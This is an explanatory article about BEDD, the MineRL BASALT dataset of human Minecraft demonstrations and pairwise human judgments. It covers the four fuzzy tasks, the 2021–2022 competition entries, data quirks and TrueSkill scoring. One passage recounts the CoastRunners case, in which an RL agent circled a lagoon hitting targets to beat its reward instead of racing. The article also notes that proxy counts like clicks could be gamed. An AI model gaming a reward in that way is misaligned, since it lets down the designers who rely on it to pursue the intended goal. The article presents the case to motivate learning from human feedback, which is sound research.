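# BEDD: the MineRL BASALT demonstrations and human-evaluation dataset

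## What is BEDD, and why was it made?

BEDD, the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, is a public dataset for training and comparing AI agents that play the video game Minecraft. It covers four "fuzzy" tasks, which people can describe and judge but which are hard to score with a program. In one, the player has to build a waterfall and take a picture of it. The tasks come from BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks), a research competition that ran in 2021 and 2022.

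Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) released *BEDD* in three parts. The Demonstrations Dataset contains 361 hours of people carrying out the tasks, with each frame of the screen paired with the player's key presses and mouse movements. The Evaluation Dataset contains 3,049 human judgments. For each one, a person watched two players attempt the same task and said which did it better, or called a draw. The third part is code for training a first agent on the demonstrations, showing its videos to new judges on a web page, and ranking it against 17 players that people have already judged, two of which are human.

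### The trouble with hand-written rewards

Researchers often train game-playing agents by reinforcement learning. They write a reward function, a rule that scores what the agent does, and the agent learns by trial and error to get the highest score it can. This works as long as the behaviour that scores highly is the behaviour the designer wanted.

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a case where an agent's reward did not match the intended task. Most people would say that the goal of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect racing well and trained an agent on it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and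 repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to the moment they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way up the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. DeepMind (2020) treats the case as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal, because the rewards changed which strategy was best.

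In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, their proposal for the first competition, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) argue that the problem is that training treats the reward function as the full definition of good behaviour in every situation. They see it as only evidence of what the designer wants, which may be wrong or incomplete. They propose giving people more ways to tell an agent what they want, such as showing it how to do the task or comparing two of its attempts. These methods are called learning from human feedback, where "feedback" means any information about the designer's intent, not only corrections.

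Such methods already existed in 2021, but Shah and colleagues argued that the usual tests made them look better than they were. Researchers tested them on benchmarks built for reinforcement learning, where the goal is often obvious from the game itself. In many Atari games, an agent that doesn't play properly gets stuck or dies, so an agent driven purely by curiosity, with no reward, does well. In Hopper, a simulated robot task, one group found that an agent given the same reward at every step still reached about a third of expert performance, because surviving is a large part of the task. The goal is much less obvious in Minecraft. A player who stays alive might be mining, farming, building or just walking about, and nothing in the game shows which of these somebody wanted. So the organisers set their tasks in Minecraft, described each one in a paragraph of English, and supplied no reward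 function.

### The four tasks

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a retrospective of the 2022 competition, reproduces the task descriptions that competitors read. The people who recorded the demonstrations worked from nearly the same text.

In FindCave, the player starts on a grassy plain and has three minutes to look for a cave. Once inside a cave, the player presses the escape key to end the episode (one attempt at a task). The player may not dig down from the surface. This is the simplest of the four tasks, but a program that works from the screen would still have to tell a cave from an overhang or a dark hollow, and a natural cave from a hole that the player made.

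MakeWaterfall starts in the mountains. The player has a bucket of water, some cobblestone, a stone pickaxe and a stone shovel, and five minutes to build a "beautiful" waterfall and then move to a spot from which to take a "scenic picture" of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the picture is whatever is on the screen when the player presses escape. Whether there is a waterfall is a factual question. Whether it is beautiful, and whether the angle does it justice, is a matter of taste, and the organisers wanted taste to count. (In 2021 the player took the picture by throwing a snowball. The form that judges read in 2022 still mentioned the snowball, although players by then used the escape key.)

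In CreateVillageAnimalPen the player starts in or near a village, carrying fences, gates, and the carrots, wheat and seeds that attract farm animals. The time limit is again five minutes. The player must build a pen next to one of the houses and get at least two animals of the same kind (chickens, cows, pigs, sheep or rabbits) into it. The pen must contain no other kind of animal and have a gate that players can easily use. A program with access to the game's data could count the animals, but the instruction "Don't harm the village" is harder to check. The description gives examples of harm, such as taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers, but also says that the player may need to reshape the ground around a house to fit the pen in. A reward function would have to distinguish this permitted digging from damage.

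BuildVillageHouse has the longest time limit, twelve minutes, of which the player should spend less than ten on construction. The player starts in or near a village with building materials for several kinds of village, because the local style depends on the landscape. The player must build a new house in that style, in a sensible place such as beside the path, without harming the village, and then turn round slowly so that all the walls and the roof are visible. According to the task description, the house should deviate slightly from the existing ones while "keeping the same 'style'", so it can't be scored by comparing it block by block with its neighbours.

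The tasks came without a reward function, but the rules allowed competitors to write their own or to script behaviour by hand. This drew an objection when the organisers discussed their launch post, *BASALT*, on the forum LessWrong in 2021. An organiser explained that people in AI safety claim that rewards are hard to specify, and that if this is true, it should be possible to set tasks where people are free to specify a reward and still fail. One reader doubted that the four tasks were hard enough, and could imagine solving MakeWaterfall without machine learning, given a massive amount of work. The organiser replied that the team had already dropped a couple of candidate tasks for that reason and expected hand-written rules to fall short on the rest. The 2022 result is slightly at odds with that expectation, because the winning team scripted large parts of its agent by hand and used trained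 networks mainly to move around and recognise things. Human players still beat the agent by a wide margin.

### Screen in, keyboard and mouse out

An agent in BASALT sees only the image on the screen, with no coordinates and no list of nearby blocks. It chooses which keys to press and how to move the mouse twenty times a second, so a three-minute episode takes 3,600 decisions and a twelve-minute one takes 14,400. To craft something, it has to open the menu and move items with the cursor, as a person would.

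This makes simple tasks hard. For example, collecting one log from a tree the agent is already facing takes 60 attack actions in a row. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) estimate that a naive random agent has a (1/2)^60 chance of doing this, or about one in a billion billion.

BEDD's rules forbid changes to the environment and any input other than the screen. Researchers may simplify the set of actions if they do so for every method they compare. The organisers set these strict rules partly for realism, since nobody can read the exact state of the physical world out of a simulator. They were also responding to experience with an older Minecraft task, ObtainDiamond. Milani and colleagues write in the BEDD paper that researchers had claimed to solve it with many methods, but that these often relied on reading the full game state, reducing the set of actions or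 simplifying the game.

A fifth task, ObtainDiamondShovel, has a reward function, unlike the other four. The agent earns points each time it gets the next item in the chain that leads to a diamond shovel. The organisers added the task in 2022 as an introductory track, so that newcomers could learn the software and get a score without waiting for human judges. Milani and colleagues kept it in the benchmark for quick experiments and so that researchers could check methods that try to learn a reward function against a known one. BEDD contains no demonstrations or judgments for this task.

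### Two competitions and a paper

Both editions of BASALT took place at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) led the first, and seven of the centre's members helped launch it, according to CHAI's *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches* (2021). Shah, Wang and colleagues report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that about 300 people registered, but only ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. Every team started with a set of demonstrations and a simple agent that the organisers had trained by behavioural cloning.

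Behavioural cloning means training a model to predict the action that a human took in each recorded situation. If o₁, …, oₜ are the frames up to some moment and aₜ is what the human did next, training adjusts the model π to minimise the sum of −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) over the whole recording. The sum falls as the model gives more probability to the human's actual choices. The method needs no reward, but it does need a record of the actions. Minecraft videos are plentiful on the web but, as OpenAI pointed out, they show what happened and not which keys the player pressed.

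OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT) was a way round this. Baker and colleagues first paid contractors to play while software logged their key presses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action at a given moment from the frames before and after it. This is easier than behavioural cloning because the later frames show the result of the action, so the model does not have to infer what the player intends. It identified key presses with 90.6 percent accuracy on recordings it had not trained on. The team then used it to label about 70,000 hours of web video and trained a large model on the labelled video by behavioural cloning. The resulting model could walk, swim, chop down trees and occasionally build a crafting table, though it averaged only 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

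The 2022 competition was built around this model. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022*, the host platform's announcement, lists the pretrained models among the main changes, along with the full human interface and the introductory track. Teams could now start with an agent that could already move around in Minecraft and fine-tune it, that is, train it further on a narrower set of data such as the BASALT demonstrations. AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules* let teams build in their own knowledge of the game but capped the data and models they could upload at 30 MB. To make sure the results were reproducible, the organisers also retrained the leading entries from the submitted code, with at most four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback across all four tasks combined.

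Participation rose to 63 teams and 504 submissions, from 37 teams and 271 submissions the year before. The number of teams that beat the organisers' own baselines rose only from 10 to 11. Milani and colleagues conclude in their retrospective that most of the growth came from less experienced entrants. The announcement had also offered $100,000 for human-level play on at least three of the four tasks, meaning that judges preferred the agent's attempt to a human's at least half the time. No agent had reached the level of human players when the BEDD paper came out in 2023.

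That gap is a large part of the reason for BEDD. The organisers had recorded the demonstrations for competitors to train on and collected the judgments to pick the winners. After the contest ended with the tasks unsolved, they turned both into a standing benchmark. Milani and colleagues published it in the NeurIPS 2023 Datasets and Benchmarks track.

They hoped in particular that others would use the judgments to train reward models. A reward model learns from human judgments to predict how good a behaviour is, and reinforcement learning can then maximise that prediction instead of a hand-written score. In the common version, the model gives clips A and B the numbers r(A) and r(B), and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). Training adjusts the numbers until these chances fit the recorded choices.

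A model can pass that test and still be of little use. NotYourRL, the team that came third in 2021, trained a model that picked the preferred clip more than 80 percent of the time on every task, but it did not visibly improve the agent. The team was short of time, so it generated the preferences by rule (human clips beat agent clips, and later clips beat earlier ones) instead of asking people. Shah and colleagues thought real human judgments would probably have helped, and BEDD provides such judgments.

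### Who made it and who paid

The BEDD paper's six authors include Rohin Shah, who had led the 2021 competition, and researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, Microsoft Research, the University of Bath, the University of Maryland and OpenAI. The paper's datasheet also credits Byron Galbraith, Steven Wang and Sharada Mohanty with creating the data. OpenAI sponsored the demonstrations. The team set aside $10,000 to pay contractors to record them, and three BASALT team members recorded some of the play themselves. The FTX Future Fund Regranting Program, Microsoft and the company Encultured AI paid for the judgments, the prizes and the computing. Collecting the judgments cost $14,849.

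### Older and larger Minecraft datasets

*MineRL* (2019) introduced an earlier and larger dataset of human Minecraft play than BEDD, with more than 500 hours and 60 million pairs of game state and action, which volunteers produced on a public server. The dataset's designed tasks have known rewards. For example, an agent chopping trees gets one point per unit of wood, and an agent sent to a location can earn points for the distance it covers. The exception is Survival, ordinary open play in which people set their own goals. Demonstrations in MineRL help an agent reach a known reward with less practice, but BASALT's tasks have no reward function, so the demonstrations have to show the agent what to achieve.

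*MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which appeared between the two competitions, is far larger still. It includes more than 730,000 YouTube videos, about 33 years of footage, plus wiki pages and Reddit posts, and defines some 3,000 tasks. BEDD is small and clean by design. Its players all used the same version of the game and the same settings, whereas web videos come with streamers' faces, altered graphics and stretches that are not Minecraft.

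They also object, fairly, that MineDojo scores a task only as success or failure. About half of MineDojo's tasks are "creative" ones with no coded test of success, and for these Fan and colleagues built an automatic judge, a model that measures how well a short clip matches a written goal. An attempt counts as a success when the match is close enough. On four tasks (finding an ocean, finding a portal, digging a hole and laying a carpet), the model's agreement with human labels was at least 97 out of 100 on F1, a standard measure. For those tasks, a yes or no covers most of what anyone would want to know. BEDD's human judges also had to say which of two houses better matched the style of the village, and the results on those four tasks are weak evidence that an automatic judge could do the same.

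## What do the demonstrations contain, and how have agents been trained on them?

OpenAI had already hired contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, to play Minecraft and talk about what they were doing. Between April and July 2022, 20 of them recorded most of the demonstrations for the four BASALT tasks, at $20 an hour. The job advertisement asked for fluent English and a microphone but not Minecraft experience, though Milani and colleagues note in the BEDD paper that people without experience did not continue with the work. The BASALT assignment did not require narration, and the team will not release any that the software picked up.

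The contractors used a modified, closed-source version of Minecraft that recorded the screen and every input. The game ran in a 720p window, and the recorder saved the video at 640 × 360 pixels and 20 frames a second, with the inputs in a separate text file. Baker and colleagues explain on the VPT project page that they disabled the options screen so that nobody could change the brightness. They also asked contractors not to open the debug overlay, though some may have opened it anyway.

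The files for OpenAI's other Minecraft recordings also contain the player's position, inventory and running counts of items used. OpenAI removed the information that agents weren't allowed to see from the BASALT files, and promised to upload the full version after the competition. That promise was still on the page in April 2025.

The four tasks take up roughly equal shares of the playing time, so the quick ones have far more episodes.

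| Task | Videos | Episodes | Hours | Size | Average length | Ended by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 5,466 | 5,466 | 91 | 165 GB | 60 s | 93% |
| MakeWaterfall | 4,230 | 4,176 | 97 | 175 GB | 84 s | 98% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 2,833 | 2,708 | 89 | 165 GB | 119 s | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 1,399 | 778 | 85 | 146 GB | 391 s | 92% |
| Total | 13,928 | 13,128 | 361 | 651 GB | 99 s | 95% |

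The dataset has 26 million frames, which at 20 frames per second is 1.3 million seconds, or 361 hours. The file sizes are consistent with that total, since most of the videos run at about 4 megabits per second, and 361 hours at that rate is 650 GB.

In their retrospective on the 2022 competition, however, Milani and colleagues give the total as "over 600h" of demonstrations. Ishida (2024), who was on the third-placed team, also gives 600 hours in the doctoral thesis *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*. That much video would fill more than 1,000 GB, and at the contractors' rate it would have cost $12,000, which exceeds the $10,000 budget. Neither source explains the figure. It may be a mistake for 600 GB, since OpenAI's page lists about 150 GB for each of the four tasks. Only the 361-hour figure fits the files.

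### The 95 percent success rate

In the last column of the table, Milani and colleagues count an episode as a "success" if the player ended it by hand instead of dying or running out of time. They did not check whether the episode ended with a cave, a waterfall, a pen or a house. The 95 percent success rate therefore means that players chose to end 95 percent of episodes, presumably because they thought they had finished.

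This count mistakes some failures for successes and some successes for failures. One FindCave episode ends in under two seconds, probably because the player pressed the wrong key, and it counts as a success. Another player found a cave in 67 episodes but explored it and went looking for others instead of quitting, so all 67 count as failures. This player may account for about a sixth of FindCave's roughly 380 failures. In several MakeWaterfall episodes, the player also finishes the task without quitting, then looks at the waterfall for three minutes until time runs out.

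How much this matters depends on the task. In FindCave, the goal is to quit inside a cave, and an experienced player is unlikely to mistake something else for one, so 93 percent is probably accurate or a little low. In BuildVillageHouse, the player can quit after building a house in the wrong style or in the middle of someone's farm, and the 92 percent would include that demonstration.

### Split recordings and stray episodes

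The recorder started a new file every five minutes. FindCave has a three-minute limit, so each of its episodes fits in one file. MakeWaterfall and CreateVillageAnimalPen episodes sometimes ran up to three seconds over their five-minute limit, which left a tiny second file. BuildVillageHouse episodes can take up three files. As a result, the dataset has 800 more videos than episodes, and 621 of the extra videos come from BuildVillageHouse.

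Training an agent on whole episodes requires rejoining the pieces, and the file names are not enough for this. Different episodes sometimes have the same ID, and the time stamps of consecutive pieces are not exactly five minutes apart. The escape key does not reliably mark the end of an episode, because players also use it to close the inventory. A few episodes have lost their first five minutes, so a file without a loading screen is not necessarily a continuation.

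Milani and colleagues settled on treating two files as part of the same episode if they have the same ID, the first is exactly five minutes long, and the player did not press escape in it while all menus were closed. They looked at the first frame of every video in the resulting split and found an error rate below 1 percent. They also published a list of episodes for each task, with the number of steps and whether the player ended the episode manually. If the player did not, a step count at the time limit means that time ran out, and a lower count means that the player died.

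Milani and colleagues released the data without cleaning it, but they looked for odd episodes by sorting on various measures and checking the extremes. In one FindCave episode, the player falls into a ravine and dies within five seconds. In another, the player ignores the task and makes stone tools. A third has more than three minutes of video but only 20 seconds of recorded actions, which is a serious fault for behavioural cloning. They estimate that such cases make up less than 1 percent of the dataset and doubt that these would affect training, but still recommend removing or checking them. The search could only find episodes that were unusual in some measurable way, so it would have missed an animal pen of normal size, finished in a normal time, with a sheep among the cows.

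The videos also differ in how the contractors' computers compressed them. About 88 percent use one profile of the H.264 standard, and most of the rest use another. People can't see the difference, but a neural network might detect it. If players with one kind of computer also played differently, a model could learn to associate their habits with traces of compression.

### Rough measures of progress

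These tasks provide no score for tracking an agent's progress during training. Milani and colleagues suggest comparing the agent with the human recordings on three simple measures: the length of the episode, the number of right-clicks (a stand-in for blocks placed) and the number of steps with a movement key pressed (a stand-in for distance travelled). Players right-clicked about 180 times per house and 20 to 40 times per waterfall or pen.

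These counts are good evidence of failure but much weaker evidence of success. An agent that never moves will not find a cave, and one that never places a block has not built a pen. But an agent could reach 180 clicks by placing blocks at random, or accumulate movement steps by walking into a wall. One that quit every FindCave episode after exactly 60 seconds, wherever it was, would match the human average. Milani and colleagues warn against training an agent to maximise or match these counts. Rewarding any of them would mean using the kind of hand-written reward function that BASALT was designed to avoid.

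### Behavioural cloning with a short memory

The organisers' baseline agent for 2022 was VPT, fine-tuned on each task's demonstrations by behavioural cloning. Ishida reports that it explored fairly well, but that in MakeWaterfall it emptied its bucket at random places and walked on. In the village tasks it ran around, occasionally dropping fences or building materials.

Ishida blames VPT's memory, which covers only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play. A player climbing a mountain with a full bucket sees much the same hillside as a player coming down with an empty one, and the state of the bucket is a small detail on the screen. The demonstrations contain both climbing and descending, and the model has little information about which to do next.

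BEDD's example code also uses behavioural cloning, but does not retrain VPT, which is hard to fine-tune because of its size. It uses VPT only to turn the recent frames into a list of numbers, zₜ, that summarises what is going on, then trains a model to predict the player's action from zₜ. As OpenAI did with VPT, it leaves out the frames in which the player did nothing. Such frames can teach an agent to freeze, because doing nothing leaves the picture unchanged, and the unchanged picture leads the agent to do nothing again.

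The team took inspiration from a successful 2022 entry that relied on imitation. Ishida's team, voggite, had built such an agent, and the BEDD paper links to its code. Voggite ran all the demonstrations through VPT once and stored the summaries. It then had to train only a small network and could shuffle the frames freely instead of feeding them in order.

Voggite also gave rare actions more weight in training. An average FindCave episode has 1,200 frames, and the player quits in only one of them. Ordinary cloning weights every frame equally, so a model can reach a low training loss without learning to quit. Voggite instead minimised the sum of −w(aₜ) log π(aₜ | zₜ), where the weight w(a) is inversely proportional to how often action a occurs. If players walked forward in half of all frames, for example, each quit would count 600 times as much as each forward step.

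To make up for the short memory, the team wrote a rule by hand that treats the agent's first "use" action, such as emptying the bucket, as the start of a new stage. In MakeWaterfall the agent then turns round, walks backwards for five seconds and ends the episode. In the two building tasks it becomes less likely to move and more likely to place things. Ishida had first tried to discover the stages automatically, by training a network to put neighbouring frames in the same group. This had the same problem as VPT, because the grouping depended on one frame or a short run of frames. Ishida attributes the hand-written rule to the competition's deadline and would have preferred a learned one.

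### Copying the nearest recording

UniTeam, which came second, did not train its agent on the tasks. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Video PreTraining Latent Space* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that finds the recorded moment most similar to its current situation and copies what the player did next.

Before play, the team runs the demonstrations through VPT and stores a vector of 1,024 numbers for each moment, along with the player's action. During play, the agent computes the same kind of vector, x, from its own recent frames. It compares x with each stored vector y by adding up the differences |xᵢ − yᵢ|, and picks the moment with the smallest total. It then copies the player's actions from that point, frame by frame, while continuing to measure the distance between its game and the recording. It searches again when the distance passes a threshold, or after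 128 frames at most. If the agent bumps into a wall that was not in the recording, for example, the distance grows quickly and it soon searches again. At the start of an episode, the agent stands still for a second to gather frames for its first search.

Malato and colleagues report that the distance fell from an average of 0.37 just before a threshold search to between 0.16 and 0.18 just after. A search for the nearest match is bound to reduce the distance, so the drop doesn't show that the copied actions were right. The method also assumes that the players handled every situation in the best possible way. An agent that followed one of the 67 recordings by the player who kept exploring could find a cave and then walk out again.

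The team then tested the method on FindCave with only the first 100 of the 5,466 recordings. In *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset*, Malato, Leopold and colleagues (2024) report that preparing the search took 32 minutes, while fine-tuning VPT on the same recordings took between 108 and 212 minutes, depending on the model's size. The search agent found a cave in about 43 percent of episodes, compared with 28, 33 and 24 percent for the small, medium and large versions of VPT. In an earlier round of tests, reported in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023), the search agent scored 40 percent and the three versions of VPT scored 15, 25 and 30 percent. The search agent did better than every version of VPT in both papers, but the order among the three versions is mostly noise, since the large one was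 the best in 2023 and the worst in 2024.

The test was easier than the real task in that an agent could succeed without recognising that it had reached a cave. Malato and colleagues disabled the quit action for all agents, partly because it is so rare in the data that a cloned agent would probably ignore it. Instead, an episode counted as a success once a separate network, trained on frames from the demonstrations, had detected a cave for five consecutive seconds. The results still show that an agent can do well using a small part of the dataset, at least on a task that is mainly walking and looking.

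### Detectors, scripts and preferences

GoUp, the winning team, used the demonstrations largely as a source of images. Its members noticed that in all four tasks the player walks around, finds a suitable place or object, and does the job there. They took still images from the recordings, labelled them by hand, and trained networks on them to recognise each target. They used 10,000 images for caves and holes, 4,000 for animals, 10,000 for flat ground (half of them counterexamples), and 1,750 for mountain tops (only 250 of which showed a mountain top). They used VPT, fine-tuned on the FindCave recordings, for walking, and a hand-written program to switch between the parts.

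In the building tasks, the script controlled most of the agent's behavior. After a network picked out ground that looked flat, the script checked it by having the agent try a few actions and comparing the images before and after. If the ground wasn't flat, the agent dug or placed blocks to level it, and moved on if that failed. For the house, the team wrote fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors, so the agent learned none of its building moves from the 85 hours of recorded house-building. The team used a Hough transform, a standard method of finding straight lines in an image, to keep the agent facing the right way.

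KAIROS came much closer to what the organisers had in mind, and one of the competition's advisers gave it a research prize although it finished well down the ranking. The team combined imitation with human preferences in a method it called Preference-Based IQ-Learning. At its centre is a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. The method adjusts Q in two ways:

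- An existing imitation algorithm, IQ-Learn, uses the demonstrations and the agent's own play to favour the actions that the human players took.
- People watch pairs of videos of the agent's attempts during training and choose the better one. Their choices train a reward model, attached to VPT, that supplies the reward for Q.

To keep the agent steady, training penalizes it for giving low probability to the demonstrators' actions and for changing too much between rounds. The preferences complement the demonstrations because they concern the mistakes a half-trained agent makes, few of which appear in the demonstrators' competent play. Another prize-winning team, KABasalt, aimed for a similar mix, but its main contribution was getting VPT to work with existing software for imitation and reinforcement learning. Both teams had to collect their own preferences because the judgments in BEDD's Evaluation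 Dataset did not exist until the competition was over.

### Licence and hosting

Milani and colleagues released both datasets under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, change and share them. The Evaluation Dataset is a zip file on Zenodo, a public research archive, with a DOI (a permanent identifier). The Demonstrations Dataset has no DOI, and its videos and action files are on OpenAI's storage. OpenAI's VPT page links to an index of the files for each task. An organiser had told competitors in the AIcrowd forum thread *[Request] Dummy data location* that the full dataset would be stored the same way as OpenAI's other VPT recordings.

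Some of those other recordings are no longer available, or never were. A dataset page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, describes an attempt to copy part of an earlier set of contractor recordings from OpenAI's server. As of August 2026, the copy had 5,460 recordings. Another 1,011, about 16 percent of those selected, had produced a "not found" error, and 29 more had unusable action files. The BASALT files have separate indexes and may be more or less complete. Anyone who trains on them should record which files were missing, since two researchers who report using "the BASALT demonstrations" may not have had the same ones.

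The Hugging Face page also includes a caution about the licence. According to OpenAI's repository, Minecraft is Microsoft's intellectual property and OpenAI does not claim to license it. Users of the recordings have to check that their intended use is allowed.

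## How were the human judgments collected and turned into scores?

The organisers collected BEDD's judgments between November 2022 and January 2023 to decide who had won the 2022 competition. They ran the submitted agents on fixed test seeds and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, to compare the resulting videos two at a time. For reference, they added videos of two expert human players and of an agent that chose actions at random.

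### One judgment from start to finish

Judges needed at least 10,000 completed jobs on MTurk and an acceptance rate of at least 99 percent. They also had to pass a short multiple-choice quiz on Minecraft, with questions such as which foods a player can eat and whether a certain monster is a Creeper, Beeper, Leaper or Reaper. Passing required getting 65 percent of the tick boxes right. Random ticking would get about half right, so the quiz tested only basic familiarity. The instructions also asked for at least five hours of experience playing Minecraft.

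When a worker accepted a job, a website picked one of the four tasks at random and showed two videos, labelled Left Player and Right Player. Both players had started from the same seed, so neither had an easier landscape.

For the MakeWaterfall task, the judge first answered whether each player had created a waterfall and whether the video ended with the player looking at a player-made waterfall. The judge then compared the two players on who moved more efficiently, who chose the better location, who took the better "picture", and who seemed more human-like. The possible answers were Left, Right, Draw and N/A, and judges were told to choose Draw for the location if neither player had made a waterfall. Finally, the judge said which player was better overall, or called a draw, and justified the choice in at least 100 characters.

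The BEDD paper includes a randomly chosen justification for this task. The judge wrote that the left player couldn't even climb the side of a mountain, while the right player didn't finish either but at least seemed to know how to move around. A check for a waterfall would have given both players zero. Milani and colleagues argue similarly for comparisons, asking how anyone would score a half-finished attempt on its own.

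The detailed questions may have influenced the overall verdict. The instructions told judges that these questions could help them decide, so the verdict is not an independent check on the other answers. The question about human-likeness came just before the verdict, which may have lowered the scores of agents that completed the task but moved like bots.

### Scale, cost and filtering

The other forms were longer. For FindCave and BuildVillageHouse, judges answered one factual question and seven comparative ones. For CreateVillageAnimalPen, they answered six factual questions, such as whether the pen had a gate, and four comparative ones. Judges also made one overall choice on each form.

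| Task | Judgments | Answers per form | Total answers | Draws | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 722 | 9 | 6,498 | 201 (28%) | 5.0 min |
| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 7 | 4,774 | 210 (31%) | 4.9 min |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 914 | 11 | 10,054 | 404 (44%) | 5.3 min |
| BuildVillageHouse | 731 | 9 | 6,579 | 320 (44%) | 6.3 min |
| Total | 3,049 | | 27,905 | 1,135 (37%) | 5.4 min |

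The total of 27,905 matches the "comparison points" that Milani and colleagues report. It is exactly the number of forms times the number of questions, so it must include questions that judges marked N/A. It also overstates the independent evidence, because one person gives up to eleven of these answers after watching a single pair of videos.

The organisers paid $3.75 per judgment, expecting each to take 15 minutes. The judges needed only about a third of that time, so they earned more than $40 an hour. They worked 273 hours in total. Including bonuses for workers who helped fix problems with the form, the total cost was $14,849, or about $4.87 for each judgment the organisers kept.

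The short judging times raise some doubt about how closely people watched. The average BuildVillageHouse judgment took just over six minutes, but two episodes that run to the time limit take 24 minutes to watch one after the other, or 12 minutes if played together. Some agents may have quit early, and some judges may have skipped through the videos or sped them up. The times also varied a lot. The BEDD paper reports a "standard error" of 315 seconds for this task, which must be the standard deviation, because a standard error that large would imply a standard deviation of more than two hours.

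In their retrospective on the 2022 competition, Milani and colleagues explain that they read the justifications to find careless work. They removed 417 of the 3,466 answers, about 12 percent, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant text. They found this check very helpful and recommend it to other competitions. The check would not catch a judge who watched ten seconds of each video and then wrote something plausible. The public release contains all the responses and a list of the workers whose answers fell short, so anyone who recalculates the results should apply the filter first.

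The remaining answers came from 65 people. The busiest judge supplied about 10 percent of them, and around ten judges supplied more than 100 each, together at least a third of the dataset. The group was still much larger than in 2021, when Shah and colleagues thanked eight people for providing all the comparisons.

### What the draws mean

Judges called a draw in 37 percent of cases. The rate was highest in the two village tasks, which the organisers took as a sign that the agents there were harder to tell apart. They collected extra judgments for both tasks to get more stable rankings.

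A draw does not show whether both players did well or both failed. Two players who never placed a fence would get the same overall verdict as two who each built a perfect pen. A user of the dataset has to look at the answers to the factual questions to tell these cases apart.

The draw rate was 80 percent in 2021 and lower in 2022. The agents had improved by 2022, when most entries could build on VPT, and this may have made the differences between them easier to see. But Milani and colleagues caution that draws may have fallen because MTurk workers replaced the hired contractors. The 2022 comparisons also included human players, who were much easier to tell apart from the agents than the agents were from each other. The draw rate is therefore a poor measure of progress between the two years.

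### How TrueSkill turns judgments into ratings

TrueSkill is a rating system that Microsoft developed to match players on its Xbox Live gaming service. *TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, 2006) models each player's skill as a normal distribution. The mean μ is the current estimate, and the standard deviation σ is the uncertainty of that estimate. A player's performance in a single match varies around their skill with standard deviation β. The match is a draw if the two performances are within a fixed margin of each other. Otherwise, the player with the higher performance wins.

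In BASALT, each agent is a player and each judgment is a match. Every agent has a separate rating for each task.

After a match, the winner's mean goes up, the loser's goes down, and both standard deviations shrink. *Rapid Skill Capture in a First-Person Shooter* (2014) sets out the update for both players, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler version with no draw margin. If the winner has rating (μ₁, σ₁) and the loser (μ₂, σ₂), the steps are:

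- c = √(2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²), the total uncertainty about the difference between the two performances
- t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / c, which is negative if the lower-rated player won
- v = φ(t) / Φ(t) and w = v(v + t), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the area under it up to t
- μ₁ rises by (σ₁² / c) × v, and μ₂ falls by (σ₂² / c) × v
- each player's σ² is multiplied by 1 − (σ² / c²) × w

Suppose two new agents meet, each with the usual starting values of μ = 25 and σ = 8.33, and β is 4.17. Then c is 13.18. The means are equal, so t = 0, v = 0.798 and w = 0.637. The winner's mean rises by (69.4 / 13.18) × 0.798, or about 4.2 points, to 29.2, and the loser's falls by the same amount to 20.8. Multiplying each variance by 0.745 lowers both standard deviations to 7.19.

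The means change more when the result is more surprising. In a rematch, another win for the same agent would move each mean by only 1.8 points, because the ratings already favoured it, while a win for the other agent would move each mean by 5.7 points.

The draw margin changes these numbers. The documentation for Heungsub Lee's *TrueSkill* (2018), a Python package that implements the system, gives a default margin corresponding to a 10 percent chance of a draw. With that setting, the winner of the first match ends with a mean of 29.4 and the loser with 20.6. If they draw instead, both means stay at 25, but both standard deviations fall to 6.46, lower than after a win. TrueSkill uses a draw as evidence that two agents are close in skill. Milani and colleagues call draws "uninformative", and a draw does give no reason to rank one new agent above another.

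Lee advises users to set the draw probability to the draw rate in their own game. At BASALT's overall rate of 37 percent, a win between two new agents would move each mean by about 5.0 points instead of 4.2. Neither the BEDD paper nor the retrospective states which setting the organisers used, and the BEDD paper refers readers to the evaluation code for details.

TrueSkill also processes the matches in order. Landfried and Mocskos criticise this in *TrueSkill Through Time* (2025) because information passes only from earlier matches to later ones, which makes the early estimates unreliable. This matters less for BASALT, where only the final ratings count. But the agents did not change during the judging, so the judgments did not need to be processed in order. Fitting them all at once would have removed any effect of their order.

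### From ratings to a single score

The organisers normalised each agent's TrueSkill mean x on each task as (x − m) / max(s, 1), where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of x across all the agents rated on that task. They then averaged each agent's four normalised scores to get its overall score.

Dividing by s stops a task with widely spread ratings from dominating the result. When all agents behave almost identically on a task, s is tiny, and the floor of 1 keeps the division from turning random differences into large ones.

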